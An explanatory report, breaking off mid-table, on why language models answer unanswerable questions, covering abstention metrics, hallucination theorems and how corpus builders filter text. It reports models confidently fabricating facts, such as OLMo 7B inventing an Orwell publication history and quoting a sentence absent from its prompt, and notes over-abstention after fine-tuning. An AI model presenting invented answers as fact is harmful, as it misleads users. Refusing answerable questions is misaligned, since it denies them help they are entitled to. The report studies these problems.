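# How the choice of training text affects language models' answers to unanswerable questions

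## Unanswerable questions and the text models learn from

An unanswerable question has no correct answer available to the person or model asked, because the answer is unknown, the premise is false or needed information is missing. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer such questions anyway. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo 7B Instruct, a small open model from 2024, when George Orwell wrote *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*. Mark Twain wrote the novel and published it in 1876, before Orwell was born. The model replied that Orwell had begun it in 1938 and finished it in 1939. It also named an American and a British publisher, with publication dates in June and July 1938, which are earlier than the completion date it had given.

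Researchers call a reply like this a hallucination, meaning a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. It would have been better for the model to abstain, which means declining to answer, saying that the answer is unknown or asking for the missing information. OLMo 7B was the worst at abstaining of the models in that benchmark, and a current system would probably answer the Tom Sawyer question correctly. But models newer than the small ones of 2024 still confidently make up answers. One of several competing explanations is that the training text, which people chose to write, publish, edit and keep, may contain few admissions of ignorance for models to imitate.

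### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over a corpus, the body of text they have collected, and at each position they adjust the model so that the token that actually follows becomes a little more probable. For a text with tokens x₁ to x_T, training lowers the quantity

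$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the total, and a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6.

Suppose 100 passages in a corpus open with the same question, and the writer answers it in 97 of them and admits ignorance in 3. A model minimizes its loss over those passages by giving a probability of 97% to an answer and 3% to an admission of ignorance. The loss does not depend on whether the 97 answers are true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the statements in a corpus carry no true or false labels. The probabilities also depend on the preceding wording, so they reflect the text that usually follows questions of a similar form. For example, a year usually follows "When did this author write that book?"

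*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes the training process in unusual detail. The largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and text in many languages, and then on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of carefully chosen material under the same objective. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens were synthetic, meaning that language models generated or rewrote them. This makes it harder to explain a model's habits by those of human writers, because people wrote only part of the corpus, although the models that produced the rest had presumably learned from human writing themselves.

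Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text in a way that its training corpus makes likely. Given a question, it may write an answer or, as on an exam paper, more questions. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses to prompts. In preference training, it learns to favor the better of two candidate responses, as judged by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own responses and a scoring program rewards the successful ones. The K2 Team used reinforcement learning to train one version of its largest model to follow instructions and abstain, so the team did not rely on the pretraining corpus alone to teach abstention.

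Researchers disagree about how deeply post-training changes a model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that models get their knowledge from pretraining and learn mainly format and style afterwards. Laubrock's comparison of six base models with their post-trained versions largely supports this view for the models' internal representations of a text, but post-training made some judgments considerably better and others considerably worse. Some stock refusal phrases clearly come from post-training. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) found no instance of "as an AI language model" in the 383 billion tokens of the Pile, a pretraining corpus, but about 2,664 per billion tokens in a set of fine-tuning examples and 4,907 per billion in a set of preference data. The Pile dates from 2020, before chatbots made the phrase common, but the phrase is also rare in Dolma,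 another pretraining corpus, at 0.28 per billion tokens. The absence of this chatbot phrase from a corpus is weak evidence about how often the corpus contains ordinary human admissions such as "I don't know".

### Kinds of unanswerable question

Some questions are unanswerable because nobody knows the answer. The benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues, which sorts its questions into six scenarios, includes a question about which country will host the 2050 Olympics. No amount of text would have settled that for a model or a person.

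The Orwell question is different because it rests on a false premise. People ask such questions in earnest. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) gives the example of the search query "what harry potter movie came out in 2008", though none came out that year. *CREPE* (2022) reports false presuppositions in 25% of questions from online forums, and notes that one can answer them by correcting the presupposition. Web text contains many such questions, and what a model learns from them depends on whether the replies correct the mistake or accept it.

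Other questions are unanswerable because they lack context. If a drug is prescribed at 5 mg per kilogram, a vet has to ask for the dog's weight before telling an owner the right dose. OLMo 7B also did badly on these questions. In one case, it was told only that a college counselor was advising Betty and James, and was asked which of them wanted to major in a STEM subject. It chose Betty and supported the choice by quoting a sentence about her interest in computer science that was not in the prompt.

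Finally, a question may have an answer that a particular model lacks. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the paper behind OpenAI's article, reports how three popular chatbots responded in May 2025 when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, knows the title, and anyone can look it up. None of the chatbots searched the web, and none gave the correct title or year.

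Whether a model can answer a question depends on the model, so it can't be determined from the question alone. When Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, they could label ambiguous and incomplete questions beforehand, but they had to run each model to find the questions beyond its abilities. A model can also be better at recognizing one kind of question than the other. On questions that demand a lot of knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at recognizing that a question was defective and 29.0 at recognizing that a sound question was beyond it.

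No author or editor can label a question in a corpus as answerable or unanswerable for every model, because the right label depends on what else the model trains on. A forum user who writes "no idea" under a question about Kalai's dissertation is saying only that they don't know the answer. "No idea" is the wrong reply for a model to learn if it also trains on the dissertation, but the right one otherwise.

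Researchers have used two approaches to avoid auditing training data for gaps. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, judged the data too vast to audit and made up animals, foods and medicines to ask about. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, similarly ask who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. Inventing the subject guarantees that the answer was not in the training data, but the question then rests on a false premise. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the second approach, a family of methods in which developers put questions to a model, note which ones it gets right, and fine-tune it to answer those and decline the rest. This requires a model to test, so the questions cannot be labelled this way before pretraining begins. The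 fine-tuned model may also decline too often.

### The hypothesis and its three claims

Language models may learn to answer unanswerable questions because of how their training text is written and selected. Each step in this hypothesis is plausible but uncertain. People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually scroll past it, while the few who know, or think they do, reply. Editing also tends to leave out gaps and failures, so encyclopedia articles seldom mention what their authors couldn't find out, and published papers rarely describe approaches that failed. The people who assemble corpora then apply rules meant to keep clear and informative text. As a result, most questions in the corpus are followed by answers, and a model trained to predict this text learns to answer questions, including those that have no answer.

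Researchers have only recently begun to study this idea. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of work on abstention, found no studies of abstention in pretraining and suggested studying how examples of refusal in corpora affect it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, make an argument close to the central hypothesis, that how often a model expresses doubt depends on the conventions of its training text and not on what it has learned about the facts.

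Three claims are tangled together here, and each could be true without the others.

Testing the claim that corpora contain little admitted ignorance requires deciding what to count. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023) used sixteen reference sentences, from "The answer is unknown" to "I'm not sure", to recognize uncertainty in models' responses, but a historian or a physicist would admit ignorance in quite different words. The count would also depend on the type of text. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted epistemic markers, the words and phrases that signal how sure a writer is, and found that their frequencies varied by type of text. Even a low count would not settle the question, because writers have no ignorance to admit in most sentences. It would be more informative to know how often writers admit ignorance when they have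 reason to, but that is much harder to measure.

This scarcity of expressed doubt may cause models to give confident false answers, but there are other explanations. Ulmer and colleagues review evidence that reward models, which stand in for human judges during post-training, score hedged statements lower than plain ones. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to tests. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, whereas "I don't know" always scores zero, so developers who pursue high scores end up with models that guess. If either of these is the main cause, models could keep guessing no matter how much doubt their training text contained.

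Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text might help even if their scarcity isn't why models answer unanswerable questions, since fine-tuning on suitable examples could suppress a habit that has another cause. It might also fail even if scarcity is the cause. In the Classical Chinese texts that Chen and colleagues used, officials often declare that "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. A model trained on many such passages would be unlikely to learn to admit ignorance only when it lacked an answer.

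### Measuring abstention

Take a model that receives 100 questions, half of them unanswerable. The numbers are invented.

| | Correct answer | False answer | Abstention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions | 35 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| All questions | 35 | 45 | 20 | 100 |

Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, here 15/50 = 30%. Over-abstention is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, here 5/50 = 10%. Either figure alone can mislead, since a program that always answered "I don't know" would score 100% on both. Liu and colleagues found that the base version of Meta's Llama-2 7B declined 7.4% of unanswerable questions and 7.1% of answerable ones, so its refusals carried almost no information about whether a question was answerable. The chat version declined 25.5% of unanswerable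 questions and 10.1% of answerable ones.

Wen and colleagues define abstention recall slightly differently. They add wrongly answered answerable questions to the denominator, reasoning that the model should have abstained on those too. Recall is then 15/(10 + 35 + 15) = 25%, and the measure also covers questions that are unknown only to this model.

Hallucination rate has no settled definition. If a model answers 35 of 100 questions correctly and 45 falsely, and abstains on 20, its rate depends on the formula. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) divides false answers by all questions, which gives 45/100 = 45%. It also reports false answers as a share of answers given, which here is 45/80 = 56%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) divides false answers by all responses that were not correct, which gives 45/65 = 69%. The choice of formula can considerably change how models compare. On SimpleQA, a test of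 short factual questions, OpenAI reports that its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% falsely and abstained on 1%, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% falsely and abstained on 52%. Their hallucination rates are 76% and 54% as a share of answers given, but 99% and 33% by the *AA-Omniscience* formula.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Studies of released models measure how often models abstain and what they do instead, but a model's behavior alone cannot separate the effects of its corpus, post-training and testing. Experiments that change only the training data can isolate its effect, so they bear most directly on whether training text causes the behavior and whether changing the text would remedy it. Models trained from scratch on a restricted corpus show what happens when whole kinds of text are missing, usually at a small scale. Word counts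 test whether admissions of ignorance are scarce in a corpus, but a count of "does not know" also includes uses that are only polite. Records of how builders assembled a corpus show what they discarded, though not what difference it made. Mathematical theory can establish which errors next-token prediction would produce even from a corpus without mistakes, and so how much is left for scarcity to explain.

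## What theory says a corpus can and cannot teach

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a base model would still make things up even if its training corpus contained no false statements and plenty of honest admissions of ignorance. The paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and is the published version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Its argument comes from learning theory and applies to any program that fits a probability distribution to text, whatever its architecture. The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion about admissions of ignorance depends on which questions in the corpus get those admissions, and the theorems leave that open.

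### Facts that follow no pattern

The argument grew out of an earlier one that did not involve questions or abstentions. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) give the example of a post about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful, but a program that writes whole posts of this kind by the same method will produce mostly false ones, because information about other people's lunches doesn't reveal what this woman ate. Kalai and Vempala call such facts arbitrary. They find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate on systematic facts, such as 572 < 120523, which it can work out from a rule.

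In their setting every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt. They assume that false statements of the relevant kind vastly outnumber true ones, and that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The model is also calibrated, which here means that the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in the training distribution. With n documents, the following then holds with a probability of at least 99%:

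$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{monofact rate} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The monofact rate, also called the singleton rate, is the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. If half of all posts about lunch report a meal that no other post mentions, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

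Kalai and Vempala discuss admissions of ignorance only in a footnote. They give the made-up prompt "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which has no true completion. A model could break off and admit that it has no idea, but they consider this unlikely if the training data contains no such retractions. This simple version of the scarcity hypothesis is hard to dispute, since a model that closely imitates its corpus will hardly ever write what the corpus never contains. The 2026 paper covers the harder case, in which the corpus does contain abstentions.

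### From writing text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues compare generating text with judging whether a text is valid. They show that a calibrated model that is bad at judging validity must make errors when it generates text.

A finite set of plausible texts can be divided into valid texts V and errors E, with "I don't know" counted as valid. The training distribution contains no errors and gives each text x probability p(x). The model generates x with probability q(x), and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a text in E.

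For the judging task, toss a coin. On heads, draw a text from the training distribution, and on tails, pick an error from E at random. Any language model can serve as the judge if one reads its probabilities in a certain way: the text passes as valid when q(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and fails otherwise. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that this judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). Theorem 1 is then

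$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |q(T) - p(T)|$$

where T is the set of texts above the threshold.

The proof deals separately with the judge's two kinds of mistake, starting with the errors that the judge wrongly passes. Each of these errors appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, so together they add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

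The judge's other mistake is to fail valid texts. Let b be the probability that a text from the training distribution falls at or below the threshold. Such texts make up b/2 of the test. By the definition of δ, the model gives a total probability of at least b − δ to texts at or below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to valid texts, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, goes to errors. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

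Theorem 2 extends this to questions and answers. The middle term becomes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. For example, a model that knows nothing about a person's birthday, trained on text that always answers such questions, may give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Every date falls below the threshold of 1/364, so δ is zero. The judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. The theorem gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the true rate is 364/365, less than a thousandth of a percentage point higher.

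The comparison is useful because researchers already understand why classifiers fail. They can fail because the data has no pattern, as with birthdays, or because the model is of the wrong kind, in which case no choice of text will help. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Since it uses only the words "out of" to make either prediction, it must get at least half of these completions wrong, however many such sentences it trains on.

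### Why training pushes toward calibration

In a talk on *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala himself raised an objection to the theorem, which seems to imply that a model must hallucinate if it cannot tell valid from invalid text. He pointed out that such a model could avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know" to everything.

The term δ explains how a model that always answers "I don't know" can avoid errors without violating the bound. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, works through this case. If "I don't know" makes up a share u of the training text and the model gives it a probability of 1, then δ is 1 − u. When the model is used to classify texts as valid or invalid, it rejects every valid text except "I don't know", so twice its misclassification rate is also 1 − u. The two cancel, and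 the bound drops below zero. A model that always abstains therefore has a large δ unless the corpus consists mostly of abstentions.

Pretraining works against a large δ. Take a model and multiply the probabilities of all texts in T by 1 + ε, then rescale so that everything again adds up to 1. If L is the original loss, the average of −ln q(x) over the training distribution, the new loss is

$$L + \ln\bigl(1 + \varepsilon\, q(T)\bigr) - p(T)\ln(1 + \varepsilon)$$

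At ε = 0, the slope of the loss is q(T) − p(T), which is either δ or −δ. If the model assigns T a probability of 70% and the training distribution assigns it 60%, the slope is 0.1, so a small negative ε lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling as ε decreases, until the model's probability for T is also 60%. A model with a large δ is therefore not at a minimum of the loss, provided it is flexible enough to make this kind of adjustment.

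Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every plausible text the same probability would have a δ of zero but be useless. Some evidence suggests that real base models meet similar requirements. On multiple-choice questions, the confidence of OpenAI's GPT-4 matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning. This support is only indirect, because choosing among four letters is much simpler than generating text.

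The theorem also shows that a model can avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. The preprint describes a program that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and declines everything else. This program is hardly a language model, but it never hallucinates, so hallucination is inevitable only for base models. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) treats this as a trade-off between avoiding false answers and guaranteeing answers over a large domain. Vempala says post-training could in principle remove hallucinations altogether, though he and his co-authors argue that benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining discourage it.

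### The singleton rate

Calculating a number from Theorem 2 requires knowing how badly the model judges validity. Kalai and colleagues calculate this for their arbitrary-facts model. Each prompt c has a set of possible answers, one of which is chosen at random to be correct, independently of all other prompts. In the training text, the response to c is the correct answer with probability α_c and "I don't know" with probability 1 − α_c. The text therefore contains no wrong answers, and its abstention rate can be set as high as desired.

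A prompt is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once in the training data. Abstentions don't count as answers, so a prompt that appears once with an answer and five times with "I don't know" is still a singleton. The singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples, including abstentions.

The singleton rate estimates how often a new example will contain an answer that the corpus lacks, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. It is the chance that an example removed at random from the corpus held the only copy of an answer. The next example from the same source should hold a new answer about as often. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves that the estimate still works when the data contains abstentions. With 100 million examples, it is accurate to within about 0.11 percentage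 points, with 99% confidence.

Training reveals nothing about the answers to questions that the corpus never answers. The proof therefore treats those answers as if someone drew them after training had finished. However the model then sorts the possible answers into valid and invalid, it is wrong half the time on average. Doubling this, as Theorem 2 requires, gives roughly the singleton rate. The exact statement is Theorem 3. For any training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99%,

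$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c. There is also an efficient algorithm that produces a calibrated model for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err} \le \text{sr} - \frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c |E_c| + 1} + \frac{13}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Suppose a model is trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, with a singleton rate of 20% and 364 wrong dates per person. The second term of the lower bound is 2/364, or 0.55%, and the third is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 1.46%. Subtracting both from the singleton rate gives a minimum error rate of 18.0% minus δ. That is 18.0% for a perfectly calibrated model and 13.0% if δ is five percentage points. The upper bound is 20% − 0.05% + 0.13%, so a good algorithm can keep errors to about 20.1% of prompts.

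The bound is informative only with a lot of data. In this case, the lower limit is only 7.7% with a million examples and is negative with ten thousand.

Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of birthdays that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples, not by the number of different birthdays. Their explanation of the result blurs this distinction by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples, in which 20 million birthdays appear once and 8 million appear ten times each. The singleton rate is 20%, but 71% of the different birthdays (20 million of 28 million) appear only once.

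Any large corpus repeats country capitals many times, so their singleton rate is near zero and the theorem gives no useful lower bound on errors. Models in fact rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles fit this pattern less well. Models have been notorious for inventing them, although most titles should appear several times because authors advertise their work. This does not contradict the theorem, which gives only a lower bound, but something other than rare facts must contribute to these errors.

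### What happens when a corpus contains more abstentions

Kalai and colleagues write that their analysis shows that removing errors from the corpus and including abstentions would not resolve most hallucinations, though they call it a natural conjecture that it would.

An extreme example, invented for this report, illustrates their point. Suppose almost no question occurs twice in a corpus. Writers correctly answer a share a of the questions and say "I don't know" to the rest, and the type of response can't be predicted from the question. The singleton rate is then about a. The calibrated algorithm in the supplement abstains on new questions exactly as often as the writers do, and otherwise picks an answer at random. For new questions about birthdays, the results are as follows.

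| Share a of corpus questions with an answer | Model abstains | False answers | Correct answers | False answers as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3% | 96.7% | 0.3% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 90% | 10.0% | 0.03% | 99.7% |

False answers fall almost tenfold from the first row to the last because the model has learned to decline more often. It has not learned which questions to decline, so the answers it still gives are as likely to be false as before. Measuring hallucination as a share of all questions would show only the improvement.

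The damage extends to questions the model could answer. If half the replies to questions about Einstein's birthday in the training text are "no idea", a calibrated model will abstain half the time on a date it has memorized. If abstentions are spread evenly over all questions, abstention recall and over-abstention both equal the abstention rate, 1 − a. The base version of Llama-2 7B behaved much like this, declining answerable and unanswerable questions about equally often.

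The illustration no longer holds when abstentions are concentrated in a recognizable type of question. Suppose half the questions in a corpus are about public figures, whose birthdays it repeats many times, and half are about private people, who each appear only once. Writers abstain on 45% of all questions. In one version of the corpus, the abstentions are spread evenly across both groups. In the other, writers answer every question about public figures but only a tenth of those about private people. The table shows what a calibrated model does with new questions of the same kinds if it can tell them apart, ignoring lucky guesses.

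| | Abstentions spread evenly | Abstentions only on private people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.5% | 50% |
| False answers | 27.5% | 5% |
| Abstentions on private people | 22.5% | 45% |
| Abstentions on public figures | 22.5% | 0% |

Both corpora contain the same number of abstentions, but the second produces less than a fifth as many false answers and no needless refusals. Theorem 3 holds for both. The probability of an answer, α_c, can differ from prompt to prompt, and the singleton rate is 27.5% in the first corpus and 5% in the second. So the theorem shows that a large number of abstentions is not enough to cure hallucination. It does not show that most hallucinations would remain if the abstentions were well placed, and the statement in *Nature* is too strong if read that way.

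The choice of added questions also matters. Suppose a developer takes the corpus of 100 million examples with a singleton rate of 20% and adds 100 million questions on other subjects, all with the reply "I don't know". The singleton rate halves to 10%, and the guaranteed minimum error rate also falls. But the error rate in the theorem is an average over prompts like those in the corpus, and half of these are now the added questions. The model may well make as many errors about birthdays as before.

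### The writer's ignorance and the model's

A forum user who writes "no idea" about Kalai's dissertation may not know something that the corpus contains. To predict such a post, a model has to predict what the user knew, whether or not the model itself knows the answer.

The opposite case, in which the writers know facts that the model has not learned, does more harm. Family members who write an obituary know when the person was born, and they give the date. A model trained on thousands of obituaries learns that a date comes at this point in the text, and it supplies one even for someone whose obituary it has never seen. Hardly anyone begins a sentence with "She was born on" and ends it with "I don't know", so the form of the sentence alone makes the model unlikely to abstain.

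The forum post *why do llms hallucinate* describes hallucinations in base models as simply incorrect predictions. It argues that developers have to change the training objective so that "I don't know" becomes the target for certain inputs. To identify those inputs, a model could use its general knowledge of what is knowable and signals of its own uncertainty. The text records neither of these, so both would have to come from the model.

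Still, the two kinds of ignorance probably overlap. If most people who see a question can't answer it, the answer is likely to be rare in the corpus too. A model could then lower its loss by making "I don't know" more probable whenever a subject is unfamiliar, and this would also help on new questions. This is the favorable case in the second table, with unfamiliarity as the recognizable type. How far it holds has to be measured, because the arbitrary-facts model puts no restriction on α_c. There is reason to doubt that it holds for private facts, because the people who write about an obscure person tend to be those who knew them, so they write most confidently about the subjects on which the model has the least information.

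### How far the assumptions hold

The theorems assume a corpus without errors, but real corpora contain them. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the data should only make a model err more. They offer no formal proof, but this is convincing, since a model that imitates a corpus with mistakes will imitate some of them.

The theorems of Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data consists of model dialogues whose questions are distributed like those the language model will later face. They admit that this is unrealistic and say that one may expect even higher error rates when the assumption fails. That is likely if users ask about things the corpus seldom mentions, but users who ask mostly about capitals and celebrities would see far fewer errors than the singleton rate of the whole corpus suggests.

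Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, raise a more substantial objection to the assumption that facts follow no pattern. They point out that if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and true ones are very rare, a model has almost no chance of producing a new truth. Yet models do make discoveries. In chemistry, for example, existing knowledge makes some untested compounds much more plausible than others. They therefore add a "frontier" of candidate statements, each with a moderate probability of being true. If every candidate has an even chance, the model can expect as many discoveries as hallucinations on the frontier.

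Kalai and Vempala had allowed for something like this, noting that a model might hallucinate less about people with predictable eating habits. Their assumption remains reasonable for birthdays. But if the objection holds, a model's capacity for discovery also grows with the singleton rate, so a developer who cut one-off facts to reduce hallucinations could lose discoveries.

Calibration is the most important assumption, and Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model can avoid hallucinating by giving it up. They work in the older setting without prompts and define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Since every training statement is true, a model that hallucinates must also innovate. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, given Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that facts are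 sparse and patternless. Giving up calibration therefore prevents hallucination only if the model stops producing statements outside its training data. Abstaining is one way to do this if "I don't know" occurs in the corpus, because it then counts as a seen statement.

Under those same assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the corpus grows and eventually becomes trivial, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Kalai and Vempala removed this dependence on corpus size only by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability. Das and Srivastava remove it without that assumption, showing that more data alone cannot eliminate hallucination in a model that still innovates.

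It is hard to check whether a given model is calibrated. According to Kalai and colleagues, the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) largely agree with the older bound. But Miao and Kearns note that the bound's miscalibration term depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unobserved. The newer δ is easier to measure because it involves only one threshold, and an auditor can compare how many training texts and how many generated texts exceed it. However, the threshold is 1/|E|, so the auditor first has to count the possible errors, which is simple for birthdays but nearly impossible for biographies.

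### Limited memory as another cause

In the arbitrary-facts model, a calibrated language model errs because the corpus lacks certain answers. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that confident errors can arise even when no answers are missing. In its setting, the language model has seen every fact, counts all other statements as false and is free to abstain. It is limited only in how much memory it has for facts without a pattern.

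One analysis treats the model as a device that gives each plausible statement a confidence score, where facts are a tiny fraction of all such statements. The memory it needs per fact, in bits, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its scores on facts and its scores on non-facts, a measure of how different the two distributions are. If the device accepts every fact and a share f of non-facts, this equals log₂(1/f), so halving f adds one bit per fact. Accepting 1% of non-facts takes 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting one in a million takes 19.9.

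Guo and Li prove that, under the logarithmic loss, the best use of limited memory is for a model to be highly confident of every fact and equally confident of some non-facts, while giving the remaining non-facts a score of zero. Forgetting some facts or becoming unsure of all of them is not optimal. They found this tendency toward confident errors in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on book identification numbers. Because these false statements get the same score as the true ones, no confidence threshold can separate them, and a stricter rule for abstaining would reject true answers along with false ones.

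Limited capacity could explain the invented references, as Kalai and Vempala themselves suggested, since a model's parameters have to hold much besides article titles. Guo and Li add that random facts share the same memory with language and reasoning, which usually take priority because they reduce the training loss more. If they are right, a model could confidently invent a reference even if the corpus listed every real one several times and contained many well-placed admissions of ignorance. Access to an outside database should then help more, since the model would not have to store the titles itself.

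## How corpus builders select and edit text

An admission of ignorance teaches a model most when it follows a recognizable kind of question that the model can't answer either. Builders partly determine how many such admissions a corpus contains, because they choose the sources, decide which replies to keep and increasingly have models write new text. Suppose someone on a science fiction forum describes the plot of a half-remembered story and asks for its title, but nobody recognizes it. According to the builders' records, this question could be lost at several points before a model trains on it.

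### Books, encyclopedias and papers

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) describes each of the Pile's 22 sources. Three are collections of books. Books3 contains 196,640 books from a private file-sharing site, and PG-19 contains 28,602 books from Project Gutenberg that were published before 1919. BookCorpus2, an enlarged version of BookCorpus, contains 17,868 books from Smashwords, a self-publishing site.

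An author who can't find a date usually leaves it out, and an editor is likely to cut a passage that raises a question without answering it. The resulting text doesn't show that anything is missing, so training on a biography that omits its subject's birthday doesn't make a model less likely to invent a birthday elsewhere.

Books leave some questions open. Characters in novels often say "I don't know", although the author could supply the answer and may do so later. Dickens died with *The Mystery of Edwin Drood* half written, so nobody can say for certain what happened to Drood. Several of Plato's dialogues end without the definition the speakers were looking for. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin wrote that the laws governing inheritance were quite unknown. Genetics has since explained much of inheritance, so some questions left open in old books now have answers.

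Wikipedia asks its editors to support what they write with published sources. An editor can write that someone's birth date is unknown if a source says so, but otherwise the article will probably leave the date out. Editors use talk pages, which are not part of the article text, to discuss what they couldn't establish.

The introduction to a scientific paper usually describes what was unknown, but the paper then reports a finding that answers the question. Grant applications are a better source of open questions, because applicants have to explain what nobody knows yet and can't report the result. The Pile includes 939,668 abstracts of applications funded by the US National Institutes of Health and related agencies, but they make up only 0.2% of its text.

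Builders also edit the papers they include. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2-Horizon's predecessor, the K2 Team removed the reference lists from the arXiv papers in its training data. Cited titles therefore appear less often in that data, which may make it harder for a model trained on it to tell real references from plausible invented ones.

The mixture of sources has changed a great deal since the Pile. The Pile's shares below come from adding up the sizes that Biderman and colleagues give for its sources before its builders gave some of them extra weight. The more recent shares come from adding up the training proportions in *K2-V2*. Code, law, mathematics and other material make up the rest.

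| Kind of text | The Pile | K2-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 35% | 57% |
| Web pages with generated questions and answers | none | 16% |
| Scientific papers and abstracts | 20% | 4.4% |
| Books (Books3, PG-19, BookCorpus2) | 14% | 0.08% |
| Stack Exchange | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Ubuntu chat logs and Hacker News | 1.1% | 0.07% |
| Wikipedia | 0.8% | 1.8% |

PG-19 is the only one of the Pile's three book collections that remains in K2-V2. The declining use of chat logs may matter more for whether models abstain. The Pile's builders kept every message except system notices from the Ubuntu help channels between 2004 and 2020. These include replies from people who couldn't help, such as "no idea, sorry", which few other sources preserve.

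### What happens to an unanswered forum question

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about three million unanswered questions from 80 sites of Stack Exchange, a network where users vote on questions and answers and the person asking can mark one answer as accepted. Whether a model trains on any of these questions depends on the rules that corpus builders apply to the network's data.

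The Pile's builders kept only the top three answers with at least three upvotes to each Stack Exchange question. EleutherAI's *stackexchange_dataset* (2020), the tool for extracting this data, produces question-answer pairs, so a question with no qualifying answer presumably drops out. OLMo 2, a later relative of the model that answered the Orwell question, used Stack Exchange in mid-training, a shorter stage of pretraining on more selective data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) gives OLMo 2's selection rule, which is stricter than the Pile's. The K2 Team instead rebuilt whole threads.

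| Corpus | Votes required | Replies kept | Question with no qualifying answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 3 for the answer | Top three answers | Apparently dropped |
| OLMo 2, mid-training | 3 for the question and 5 for the answer | Accepted answers | Dropped |
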